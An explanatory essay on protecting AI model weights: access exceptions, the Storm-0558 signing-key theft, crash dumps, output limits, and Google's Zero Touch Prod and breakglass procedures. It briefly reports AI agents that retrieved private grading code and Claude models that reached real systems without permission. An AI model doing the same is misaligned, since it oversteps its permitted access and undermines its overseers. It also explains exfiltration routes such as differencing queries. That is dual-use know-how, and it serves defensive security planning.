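A company that restricts access to its weights will still grant exceptions, because a stalled training run or a broken service costs money by the hour. Each exception is supposed to end with the task, but in ordinary computer security many stay open, and attackers look for them. Hackers obtained a Microsoft signing key and used it in 2023 to read government email. They may have reached the key through a route opened by a debugging practice, although nobody has proved this.

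### The 2023 email intrusion

When someone logs in to an online service, the login system issues an access token, a short message that identifies the user. (These tokens are unrelated to a language model's tokens.) The login system signs the message with a secret key, and other services accept any access token with a valid signature. Anyone who has the key can therefore forge access tokens for other people.

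A hacking group Microsoft calls Storm-0558 did this in May and June 2023 with a key that Microsoft had created in 2016. The group read the mail of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board, a US government panel that investigated major cyber incidents, describes the group as affiliated with China. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

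The State Department noticed the intrusion first. It had paid for a licence with more detailed logs and had written its own alert for unusual access to mailboxes. Microsoft initially assumed that the hackers had stolen passwords or taken over devices. Ten days later it discovered that the hackers' access tokens carried Microsoft's signature but had not come from its login system.

Two further failures made the key much more useful to the hackers. It was meant only for consumer accounts, but Microsoft's mail system for organisations also accepted it, because developers wrongly assumed that a shared software library checked which accounts a key was for. Microsoft had also planned to retire the key in March 2021, but it replaced consumer keys by hand and stopped doing so altogether that year after the procedure contributed to a major outage. It had no automatic system to alert the responsible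 teams to the age of active keys, so this one kept working until June 2023.

### How the key may have left

A crash dump is a copy of a program's memory, saved when the program fails so that engineers can find out why. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (September 2023) traced the theft to such a dump, created when the consumer signing system crashed in April 2021. The system's dumps were supposed to leave out sensitive data, but a race condition (a fault that depends on the exact timing of operations) let the key into this one, and Microsoft's systems did not detect it.

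Engineers then moved the dump from the isolated production network to a debugging environment on the internet-connected corporate network. Microsoft wrote that this followed its standard debugging process. A credential scan there also missed the key. Storm-0558 later took over the corporate account of an engineer who had access to that environment. Microsoft no longer had logs that could show the theft, but called this the most probable way the group got the key.

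In March 2024 Microsoft corrected several parts of this account. It had not found any crash dump that contained the key. The race condition affected whether a dump could leave the signing environment, not whether the key could be in the dump. When Microsoft described moving dumps as standard, it had meant only that its rules did not forbid this at the time, though they do now. Its leading hypothesis was still that operational errors let the key out of the signing environment and that the hackers found it in a debugging environment.

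The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that Microsoft did not know how or when the group had obtained the key, and had no evidence that the key had ever been in a crash dump. Microsoft was investigating 46 hypotheses, including one that the hackers had a quantum computer. In November 2023, Microsoft told the Board that its September account was inaccurate and that it had realised this soon after publishing it. It corrected the account only four months later, after repeated questions from the Board.

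| Claim | Standing in March 2024 |
|---|---|
| The hackers signed their access tokens with the 2016 key | established |
| The key was still valid two years after its planned retirement | established |
| The mail system wrongly accepted a consumer key | established |
| The group was in Microsoft's corporate network in 2021 | reported by Microsoft |
| That earlier break-in led to the theft of the key | suspected, no direct evidence |
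| The key left its isolated network through operational errors | Microsoft's leading hypothesis |
| A crash dump contained the key | no such dump found |

The 2021 break-in also involved access that nobody had checked closely enough. Microsoft had bought Affirmed Networks and given an Affirmed engineer a corporate login. Microsoft believes Storm-0558 had compromised the engineer's device before the purchase.

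Microsoft had no rule against carrying debugging files out of its highly isolated network, but the case doesn't prove that a crash dump leaked the key. If Microsoft had retired the key on time, the hackers could not have used it in 2023, however they had obtained it. The crash in Microsoft's original account also came a month after the planned retirement.

### What a crash dump of a model server could contain

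A signing key usually takes up no more than a few kilobytes, so no practical output limit would have blocked it. Model weights are much larger, but a server's memory dump can be large enough to contain them. A server with eight 80 GB chips has 640 GB of chip memory, which can hold a 500-billion-parameter model at 8 bits per weight. A full dump of that server would contain a complete copy of the model. In ByteDance's 405-billion-parameter training run, each chip held a 128th of the weights, so an engineer would need dumps from sixteen such servers to get a complete copy.

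RAND's connection of 400 KB an hour would take more than 180 years to send a 640 GB dump, so an output limit that low would block it. An engineer with a crashed service may then ask for a way around the limit. If the company opens a faster connection for crash dumps, an intruder can send weights out through it by labelling them as a dump.

Filtering dumps before they leave the protected system is hard to rely on. Microsoft's scanners look for credentials, and the company found limitations even in those. Weights have no fixed format for a scanner to recognize, so it might have to stop every large block of numbers. Not recording the weights is safer. Nvidia's debugging software can write a lightweight dump that omits the contents of the chip's memory but still records where each part of the program stopped. The host computer needs the same precaution, since programs such as ByteCheckpoint unpack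 weights in its ordinary memory. Lightweight dumps won't explain every crash. For the rest, engineers can examine the full dump inside the protected system and delete it there.

### Why temporary access stays open

People who grant access to solve an immediate problem have little incentive to withdraw it later, because doing so solves nobody's problem and might break something. Microsoft's pause in replacing its keys followed this pattern. The company understandably stopped after an outage, but it never resumed. It planned to automate the process, as it had for business accounts, but had not done so for the consumer system by the time of the intrusion.

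Even a deliberate clean-up can miss permissions. In October 2023, hackers stole some credentials belonging to the internet company Cloudflare through its login provider, Okta. Cloudflare replaced the stolen credentials except those for one access token and three service accounts, which it wrongly believed were unused. The hackers used all four to get into its internal systems the next month.

Copies can also outlive their purpose. In 2020 Microsoft's AI researchers published a link for downloading open models. The link gave access to the whole storage account, which held 38 TB of data, including backups of two former employees' workstations with passwords and private keys. It was due to expire in October 2021, but somebody renewed it until 2051. The security company Wiz found the link in June 2023. A checkpoint that an engineer copied for debugging and then forgot could sit in the same kind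 of storage.

Service accounts, which are used by programs rather than people, are harder to clean up. Companies usually withdraw access when an employee resigns or changes jobs, but neither event occurs with a service account. In late 2023 Russian state hackers guessed the password of an old test account at Microsoft. They used it to take control of an old test application that still had extensive rights in the company's corporate network, and read senior executives' mail. A likely equivalent for model weights is an evaluation job that once needed to load a single checkpoint, but whose account can still read every later one.

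Data can also be left behind in memory that people don't usually think of as storage. In 2024 Trail of Bits showed that graphics chips from several makers did not clear a small, fast memory between programs. On one AMD card, a second program could collect about 181 MB of leftover data each time a user queried a 7-billion-parameter model, enough to reconstruct the model's answer. The researchers recovered text rather than a full set of weights, but their work shows why a shared machine should clear its memory and caches before anyone else uses it.

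An exception is harder to remove once other tools depend on it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes such a case from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Anthropic had a setting for internal use that turned off its filters against biological weapons, and the platforms where outside contractors rate and test its models used the same setting. From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 people, vetted by vendors rather than by Anthropic, exchanged messages with models without these filters.

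The setting also turned off the record of suspicious messages, so nobody saw warnings. When Anthropic later searched the transcripts, it found no clearly concerning misuse. It also wrote that the discovery made it more likely that other, similar problems existed. The contractors never had access to weights, but a bypass for reading weights could spread in the same way if an engineer built it into a popular tool.

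### Three forgotten exceptions a month

Suppose a company grants 20 exceptions a month and each task takes three days. The average number open at once is

number open = exceptions per month × average duration in months

or 20 × 0.1 = 2. Now suppose the company closes 17 of the 20 on time and forgets the other three. After a year, 36 forgotten exceptions are open. If each belongs to a different person and allows them to copy weights, the company passes RAND's limit of 20 people with that permission in the seventh month.

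Suppose also that an intruder has a 0.1 percent chance each month of taking over any given exception. The chance of at least one takeover is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, where n is the sum of the months each exception is open. For the forgotten exceptions, that sum is 216 in the first year, because those from January stay open for most of the year and those from December only for days.

| | Open after a year | Chance of a takeover in that year |
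|---|---|---|
| Exceptions still in use | 2 | 2.4% |
| Forgotten, with no expiry date | 36 | 19% |
| Forgotten, expiring after 30 days | 3 | 3.5% |

Without expiry dates, the chance rises to 48 percent in the second year. The 0.1 percent figure is invented, and one careless administrator could expose many exceptions at once. But the comparison between the rows depends mostly on how long the exceptions last. The company in this example closes 85 percent of its exceptions on time, but the other 15 percent cause most of its risk.

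If each forgotten exception also had one of RAND's 1 GB monthly quotas, together they would allow 216 GB of output in the first year, most of a 250 GB copy of the weights.

### What AI companies disclose

Anthropic has published more about such controls than most. In October 2024, it planned to give researchers convenient tools that don't require direct access to weights, and to replace lasting high-level access with temporary permissions.

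Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (May 2025) describes the protections Anthropic put in place for Claude Opus 4. ASL-3 is one of Anthropic's own levels of protection and differs from RAND's SL3. An employee who needs access to weights has to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. An intruder who takes over one account therefore can't approve their own request. The permission expires automatically, even if everyone forgets about it.

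Anthropic also introduced preliminary limits on the data leaving the systems that hold its weights, and called them experimental. It hoped to lower them over time until an intruder would struggle to steal the weights before somebody noticed. Setting the limits had already forced the company to find out which data was leaving its systems and why. It did not publish the limits, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take.

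The same document lists reducing "exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among the remaining work, along with measuring better how promptly the company resolves them. Anthropic does not say how many there are or how long they last. An outsider could learn more about its access controls from those two figures than from the number of controls, which it puts at more than 100. Publishing the figures might also help an intruder, but the company could at least show them to outside evaluators.

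Google DeepMind wrote in 2025 that many teams need access to weights. That supports the experts in RAND's study who thought it infeasible to restrict access to a few dozen people. However, most of the tasks examined so far use a model's weights without requiring the team to read or copy them, so the number of teams is a poor guide to how many exceptions a company would need.

In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, but by October it had built prototype isolated environments and run workloads in them to find out how much they would reduce productivity. It did not publish its findings on productivity. It planned to move some systems that serve models into isolated environments soon, but had done little on the matching physical security.

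### Insiders whom the standard left out

A week before Anthropic announced those controls, it narrowed the list of attackers that ASL-3 security was meant to stop. The only insiders the standard covered were "basic" ones, who had no access to systems that process model weights and couldn't request it. The policy classed anyone who had such access, or could request it for a limited time, as a "sophisticated" insider, regardless of their hacking skill. This put everyone who could use the two-person approval system outside the standard's scope. RAND's SL3, by contrast, is supposed to withstand company insiders.

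Critics objected that Anthropic had called the change minor without saying how many people it affected. If "systems that process model weights" means any way of working with the weights other than a secure, restricted interface, a large share of the technical staff could be affected. They also pointed out that criminals often get in by hacking an employee and using that employee's access. A company that can't stop its own engineer might not stop a criminal who has the engineer's laptop. Others asked whether the staff and executives of the cloud companies that run Claude counted as insiders.

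Anthropic's stated reason was that the exclusion made little difference to the risks it had in mind. Its main concern was that many people could get help with weapons from a model without safeguards. It expected this to happen more often through a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past the safeguards, than through theft by one of a few employees. For AI systems that do research, it worried more about sabotage by the systems themselves.

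Anthropic staff also told the critics that the same protections apply at the company's cloud partners, and that they did not believe thousands of people there had authorised access to the weights. One staff member had understood "sophisticated insider" to mean someone with authorised access and did not know why the policy used the broader wording.

The company's reason is plausible for a model whose main danger is that many people might misuse it. It is weaker for a model that a state would want to steal, since one employee would be enough. Two-person approval partly addresses the critics' point about hacked employees, because criminals would also have to deceive or compromise a second person. But once a request is approved, only the expiry time and the output limit restrict a criminal who controls the engineer's laptop.

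Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 2026, no longer sets out future security as a fixed list of controls for each level. It keeps the company's promise to maintain protections at least as strong as ASL-3. It also recommends that even malicious employees with the highest access, including the chief executive, should not be able to use that access to cause a catastrophe. This recommendation applies only once AI can largely automate research. It is meant for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following it alone. For that stage, Anthropic itself plans to record all critical development work and have AI search the records for threats, including suspicious behaviour by staff.

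### AI agents with engineering permissions

AI agents may soon make many of the requests for access. OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its agents, working without help, completed 79 percent of the tasks it gave them in monitoring training runs and 25 percent of those in writing code that serves models. These tasks would take a person two to four hours.

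The agents are therefore best at work that needs little access. An agent that monitors a run has to read the loss and perhaps restart the job, as the K2-Horizon monitor does. Serving code needs more trials on real hardware, but engineers and agents can run most of them with dummy weights. There is also little reason to give wider permissions to an agent that fails three times out of four, although a person who has to step in when it gets stuck may be tempted to grant them in the hope of preventing this.

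Agents could also make more requests than a few people can review. If a thousand agents each requested access once a day and a person spent five minutes on each request, the reviews would take 83 hours, the working day of about ten people. A company could let another AI system approve the requests. Anthropic already uses Claude to help people review routine code changes, mainly in less sensitive files. But if the agent and its reviewer are copies of the same model, they may share blind spots or fall for the same trick, so the second approval adds less protection than a second person's would.

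An easier solution is to design the work so that agents rarely need to ask for exceptions. Each agent can have its own account with only the permissions its task requires, and the account can be closed when the task ends. The agent should not inherit the permissions of the engineer who started it. The Next Web reports that Anthropic gave Claude access to internal messages, documents and code to check a draft of its August 2026 risk report. The check took 24 minutes, so no permission needed to last longer than an hour.

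An agent also tries more routes than a tired engineer would, including ones left open by accident. According to OpenAI, several of its agents ran commands on the company's research computers in July 2026 and retrieved private grading code. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models got into real computer systems without permission. Anthropic had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking for a test, and a wrong setting in an outside company's test environment let them reach the internet. The test might have been harmless if the isolation had worked, so an exception for an agent should never depend on a single barrier.

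### Leaving a production system down

Under RAND's SL5 rule, a company should leave a failed production system down rather than connect an outside device to debug it. The device could bring in malicious software, and a laptop with a 2 TB disk could carry away eight 4-bit copies of a 500-billion-parameter model. People are most likely to grant a bad exception during an outage, and under the rule nobody has to judge then whether the fault is serious enough to justify one.

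The rule can be expensive. Meta had 419 failures in 54 days of training on 16,000 chips. If one failure in a hundred had needed a tool that was not already inside, and approving and installing each tool had taken a day, Meta would have lost about four days. At $2 per chip per hour, the idle chips would have cost about $3 million, and the model would have been four days late. When a service is down, the main loss is income. DeepSeek put the theoretical income of its V3 and R1 service at about $562,000 a day, more than six times the cost of the machines, and customers might not come back after a long outage.

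Preparation can reduce these losses. The company can keep signed debugging tools, spare machines and the last working version of its software inside the network. Engineers can replace a faulty server and destroy its disks instead of repairing it. They can also try to reproduce the fault outside the network on dummy weights, then send in a reviewed fix. These measures still leave the rare fault that appears only on the real system and that none of the tools inside can explain. A company that can't accept days of downtime for such a fault could keep a closely logged emergency route, as Google does for its production systems, but it would then fall short of RAND's SL5.

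## Replacing direct access with tools at Google

Google's emergency route is the last resort in a program called Zero Touch Prod. "Prod" is short for production, the live systems that serve users. The program requires every change to these systems to be made by automation, checked by software beforehand, or made through an audited emergency procedure. Engineers used to log in to the machines and type commands, much as machine learning engineers now load weights and run whatever they like on them. Google's experience is therefore some evidence of how engineers cope without direct access, although the company designed the program for a different problem.

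### Typos and the 13 percent estimate

*Zero Touch Prod* (Czapiński and Wolafka, 2019), a talk by two Google engineers, describes the accidents the company wanted to prevent. In one, an engineer tries to shut down a service in a cluster with no users, but mistypes the cluster's name and shuts the service down in a cluster that is serving customers. In another, an engineer writes a quick script to delete old data, and a mistake in it affects every machine. Someone who has stolen an engineer's password could do the same things on purpose.

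The risk grows with the number of people who have access. Czapiński and Wolafka assume that 14 engineers share the on-call duty for a service, so 100 services need 1,400. If each engineer has a 0.1 percent chance of causing a major outage, the chance of at least one outage is 1.4 percent for 14 engineers and 75 percent for 1,400.

Google also estimated how many real outages the program could have prevented. Its engineers set criteria for classifying outages, applied them to a sample of postmortems (the reports that teams write after an outage), and extrapolated to all postmortems. They concluded that Zero Touch Prod could have prevented or reduced about 13 percent of the outages in scope, and that this would have saved much more than the program cost. The figure is based on judgment about what the tools would have caught, not a measured fall in outages, and it does not cover theft.

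### One command, step by step

Google's book *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (2020) describes a proxy, a program that sits between engineers and machines and runs the engineers' commands for them. In the book's example, an engineer who wants to stop a job on Borg, the system that runs Google's programs across its data centres, types the usual command with the proxy's name in front of it.

1. The proxy logs the request and every check that follows.
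2. It confirms that the engineer belongs to a group that the policy allows to use the Borg tool.
3. Because the command is sensitive, the proxy waits for approval from someone in a second group, the lead administrators.
4. After the approval, it runs the command.
5. It returns the complete output to the engineer, along with any error messages.

The machines accept direct connections only in emergencies, because engineers could otherwise skip the proxy. The proxy acts under the engineer's identity and has no powerful account of its own, which limits what an intruder gains by taking it over. Harmless commands, such as listing how much memory a service uses, can run without approval.

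The second person is a weaker safeguard than it seems. Barrett, Joyner and colleagues point out in *Design for Least Privilege*, another chapter of the book, that an engineer may not dare to refuse a manager standing at their desk. The two people also use the same kind of workstation, so an intruder who can break into one can probably break into the other. For very risky operations, the chapter suggests that the requester also confirm the request on a specially secured phone.

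### Breaking the glass

The emergency procedure is called breakglass, after fire alarms kept behind a pane of glass. Google needs it because the proxy can fail, and fixing an outage may require a command that no tool offers.

*How Google SREs Modify Production Resources Securely & Safely* (Beekley and Bird, 2022) explains when the team may use emergency ("break-glass") access. Engineers first have to try automation, then a tool that guides them through the change, and then a single command that a colleague approves for one use. They may use emergency access only if an incident needs an immediate change, the tools can't make it, and the approval system is down. They must also be people who should have access to the system they need to change. The team practises the procedure regularly so that nobody has to learn it during an outage.

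Somebody reviews every use of break-glass access afterwards. According to Beekley and Bird, a member of a separate team asks the engineer why they used it. Barrett and colleagues describe how a team might go through the past week's cases at its regular meeting, where colleagues are well placed to notice that someone keeps opening a system they don't need. A central team looks for intruders who move from one team's systems to another's. If engineers keep using break-glass access for the same task, the normal tools probably lack a function that the team can add.

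These reviews depend on good logs, which are hard to get once an engineer has an open session on a machine. A login record doesn't show what the engineer did, and Barrett and colleagues warn that a knowledgeable insider can easily get around many programs that record typed commands.

Even in an emergency, Google requires a second person's approval for its most sensitive services, such as those that manage identities and logins. *How Google protects its production services* (Google, 2024) describes one exception, for when the company has locked itself out of its own systems. Google keeps the keys for this offline on tamper-resistant hardware and records everything that happens in the session. Other temporary permissions usually last less than a day, so forgotten ones don't pile up.

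### How Google moved its engineers off direct logins

Direct logins had survived at Google because engineers used them to debug machines and to learn how the systems worked, and because the better tools might not be available in a disaster. *The Path to Zero-Touch Production*, a 2024 conference talk, notes that even companies with strong security programs tend to develop routines in which engineers touch production every day.

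Google first logged all direct logins centrally, then took away most employees' ability to log in to production machines. Teams that ran a short list of known commands instead got narrow tools that do only those things and return data in a fixed format. Google prefers these tools because they are the safest and easiest to audit. Teams that couldn't predict their commands got a proxy that can run almost any command but requires a colleague's approval for those outside the team's usual instructions. A few teams that work on low-level infrastructure kept full logins, but need a second person's approval for each one. Developers can still log in to test machines that serve no users.

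Engineers feared that the new controls would slow them down, or that they would suddenly lose access to something critical. Adkins, Valchev and colleagues, in *Building a Culture of Security and Reliability*, call it a myth that such improvements must create friction. Barrett and colleagues admit in the same book that new approval steps can reduce productivity, especially if people have to wait. The second view is more believable, and waiting slows down someone who needs thirty approvals a day more than someone who needs one a month.

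Adkins and colleagues recommend making a new control optional before making it mandatory, and tightening it gradually. For example, a system that prompts engineers to justify their access can at first only warn them about a poor justification, and start locking people out once most of the justifications are good. The breakglass procedure also reassures nervous teams that they can get in if the tools fail. Managers can follow progress on dashboards that show, for instance, how many people still have production access and how often they use emergency procedures without an emergency. An earlier Google service that checked changes for safety, described by Perot and Schulman (2018), let engineers override its decisions, but every override expired automatically.

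Beekley and Bird's team began to enforce the full policy at the start of 2022. The number of individually approved commands fell to half the previous year's, and nobody on the team kept permanent access that they could use alone. Beekley and Bird describe only their own team's experience and caution that other parts of Google may work differently.

### The same request for a checkpoint

A similar proxy could handle many requests about weights. Suppose an engineer wants the largest value in each layer of a checkpoint, to see whether some weights have grown too large. With raw access, they would load perhaps 2 TB of weights to compute a hundred numbers.

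With a proxy, an engineer who wants the largest value in each layer names the checkpoint and chooses the function from a list. The proxy confirms the engineer's identity and checks that their team may use this function on this model. Nobody has to approve the request, because the security team has already reviewed the function and the size of its output is fixed. A program inside the protected system reads all the weights and returns each layer's name and largest value. At 40 bytes per layer, the output for 100 layers is 4 KB, which RAND's output-limited server could send in 36 seconds. The log records the engineer, the time, the checkpoint, the function and the number of bytes sent.

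This is easier than Google's case in one respect, because the request only reads the checkpoint. A typo can return the wrong numbers but can't take down a service.

### Small answers that contain weights

A tool that reports the largest value in each layer reveals one weight per layer. That is harmless, but engineers will soon want a more flexible tool, such as one that works on any range of weights they choose. If the range can be as small as one weight, the tool becomes the function RAND warned about, which can read out a model one weight at a time.

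A minimum range size doesn't solve this. Suppose the tool returns sums and accepts only ranges of at least 1,000 weights. An engineer makes two requests that look like ordinary statistics, one for the sum of weights 1 to 1,000 and one for the sum of weights 1 to 1,001. If the results are 12.40 and 12.43, weight 1,001 must be 0.03.

An output limit slows this theft. At four bytes an answer, a limit of 400 KB an hour allows 100,000 answers an hour. Stealing a trillion weights at that rate would take more than 1,100 years, but a single table of 100 million weights would take only six weeks. Letting the tool accept only whole layers is safer, because it then has only 100 possible answers for each checkpoint, however often anyone asks.

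In the book's example, Google's proxy for commands returns everything the command prints, and the sample policy lets administrators use the Borg tool with any options. If a company copied this design for a tool that reads weights, an engineer could use it to print a whole checkpoint. The proxy would return the checkpoint after checking the engineer's identity, getting the approval and logging the command correctly.

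Google also uses its proxies to protect data. Czapiński and Wolafka describe limits on how quickly engineers can query user data, which prevent them from collecting it in bulk. This part of the program comes closest to protecting weights. Limiting the number of requests helps protect user data because it consists of many separate records. But a checkpoint can be a single file, so a limit protects it only if it counts bytes, as does the cap on the Weight Enclave proposed by Thiergart and colleagues.

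Reviewing emergencies afterwards also works less well for weights. If an engineer wrongly stops a job, someone can restart it and the weekly review helps prevent the next mistake, but if the engineer copies a checkpoint to an outside machine, reviewers find out too late. A breakglass procedure for weights could therefore let an engineer run unreviewed code during an emergency, but it should leave the output limit in place.

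### Questions that change every day

Most production work is repetitive. Engineers stop jobs, restart machines and redirect traffic, and a tool for one of these tasks may be useful for years. Beekley and Bird's rule is that when a planned project needs a command that no tool offers, engineers should build the tool before making the change. The same rule would suit recurring work on weights, such as converting checkpoints, which a company can already run as audited jobs. It would often waste time in exploratory research, because a researcher may abandon an idea within hours.

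Researchers are more like the Google teams that can't predict their commands. Those teams rely on colleagues to approve unusual commands one by one, which is practical when each command is a single line. Beekley and Bird say approving a change to traffic routing takes about a minute. A colleague might need ten minutes to read a new analysis program, so a researcher who tries twenty programs a day would take up more than three hours of someone else's time. The colleague might still overlook a calculation that returns weights. An isolated room, or a system that runs unreviewed code but strictly limits its output, would suit researchers better than a proxy.

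Google requires most production software to come from reviewed code, but acknowledges that this can slow down the early stages of a new system. It therefore lets some experiments that involve no sensitive data run without the requirement, on separate machines. An AI company can do the same for experiments with public models and random weights, but not for experiments on its best model, because that model's weights are the sensitive data.

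Zero Touch Prod is therefore good evidence that a large company can replace most direct access for repetitive work if it builds the tools and keeps emergency access. It is weak evidence that the same would work for exploratory research, and Google has been more cautious about removing access to its own model weights. The first version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, set out increasingly strict levels of security. At the second level above ordinary practice, employees outside the core research team would lose independent access to raw weights, with exceptions for business needs. The core team would keep independent access at that level and the next, but at the next level only from hardened workstations. Only the highest level would generally bar people from accessing the weights even with a colleague's approval.

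Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lists measures to prevent one person from gaining access alone under its Security Level 3. It recommends this level for models that have substantially accelerated AI development. It recommends a lower level for models that could greatly help with biological or cyber attacks, partly because higher security for cyber models would hinder innovation too much.
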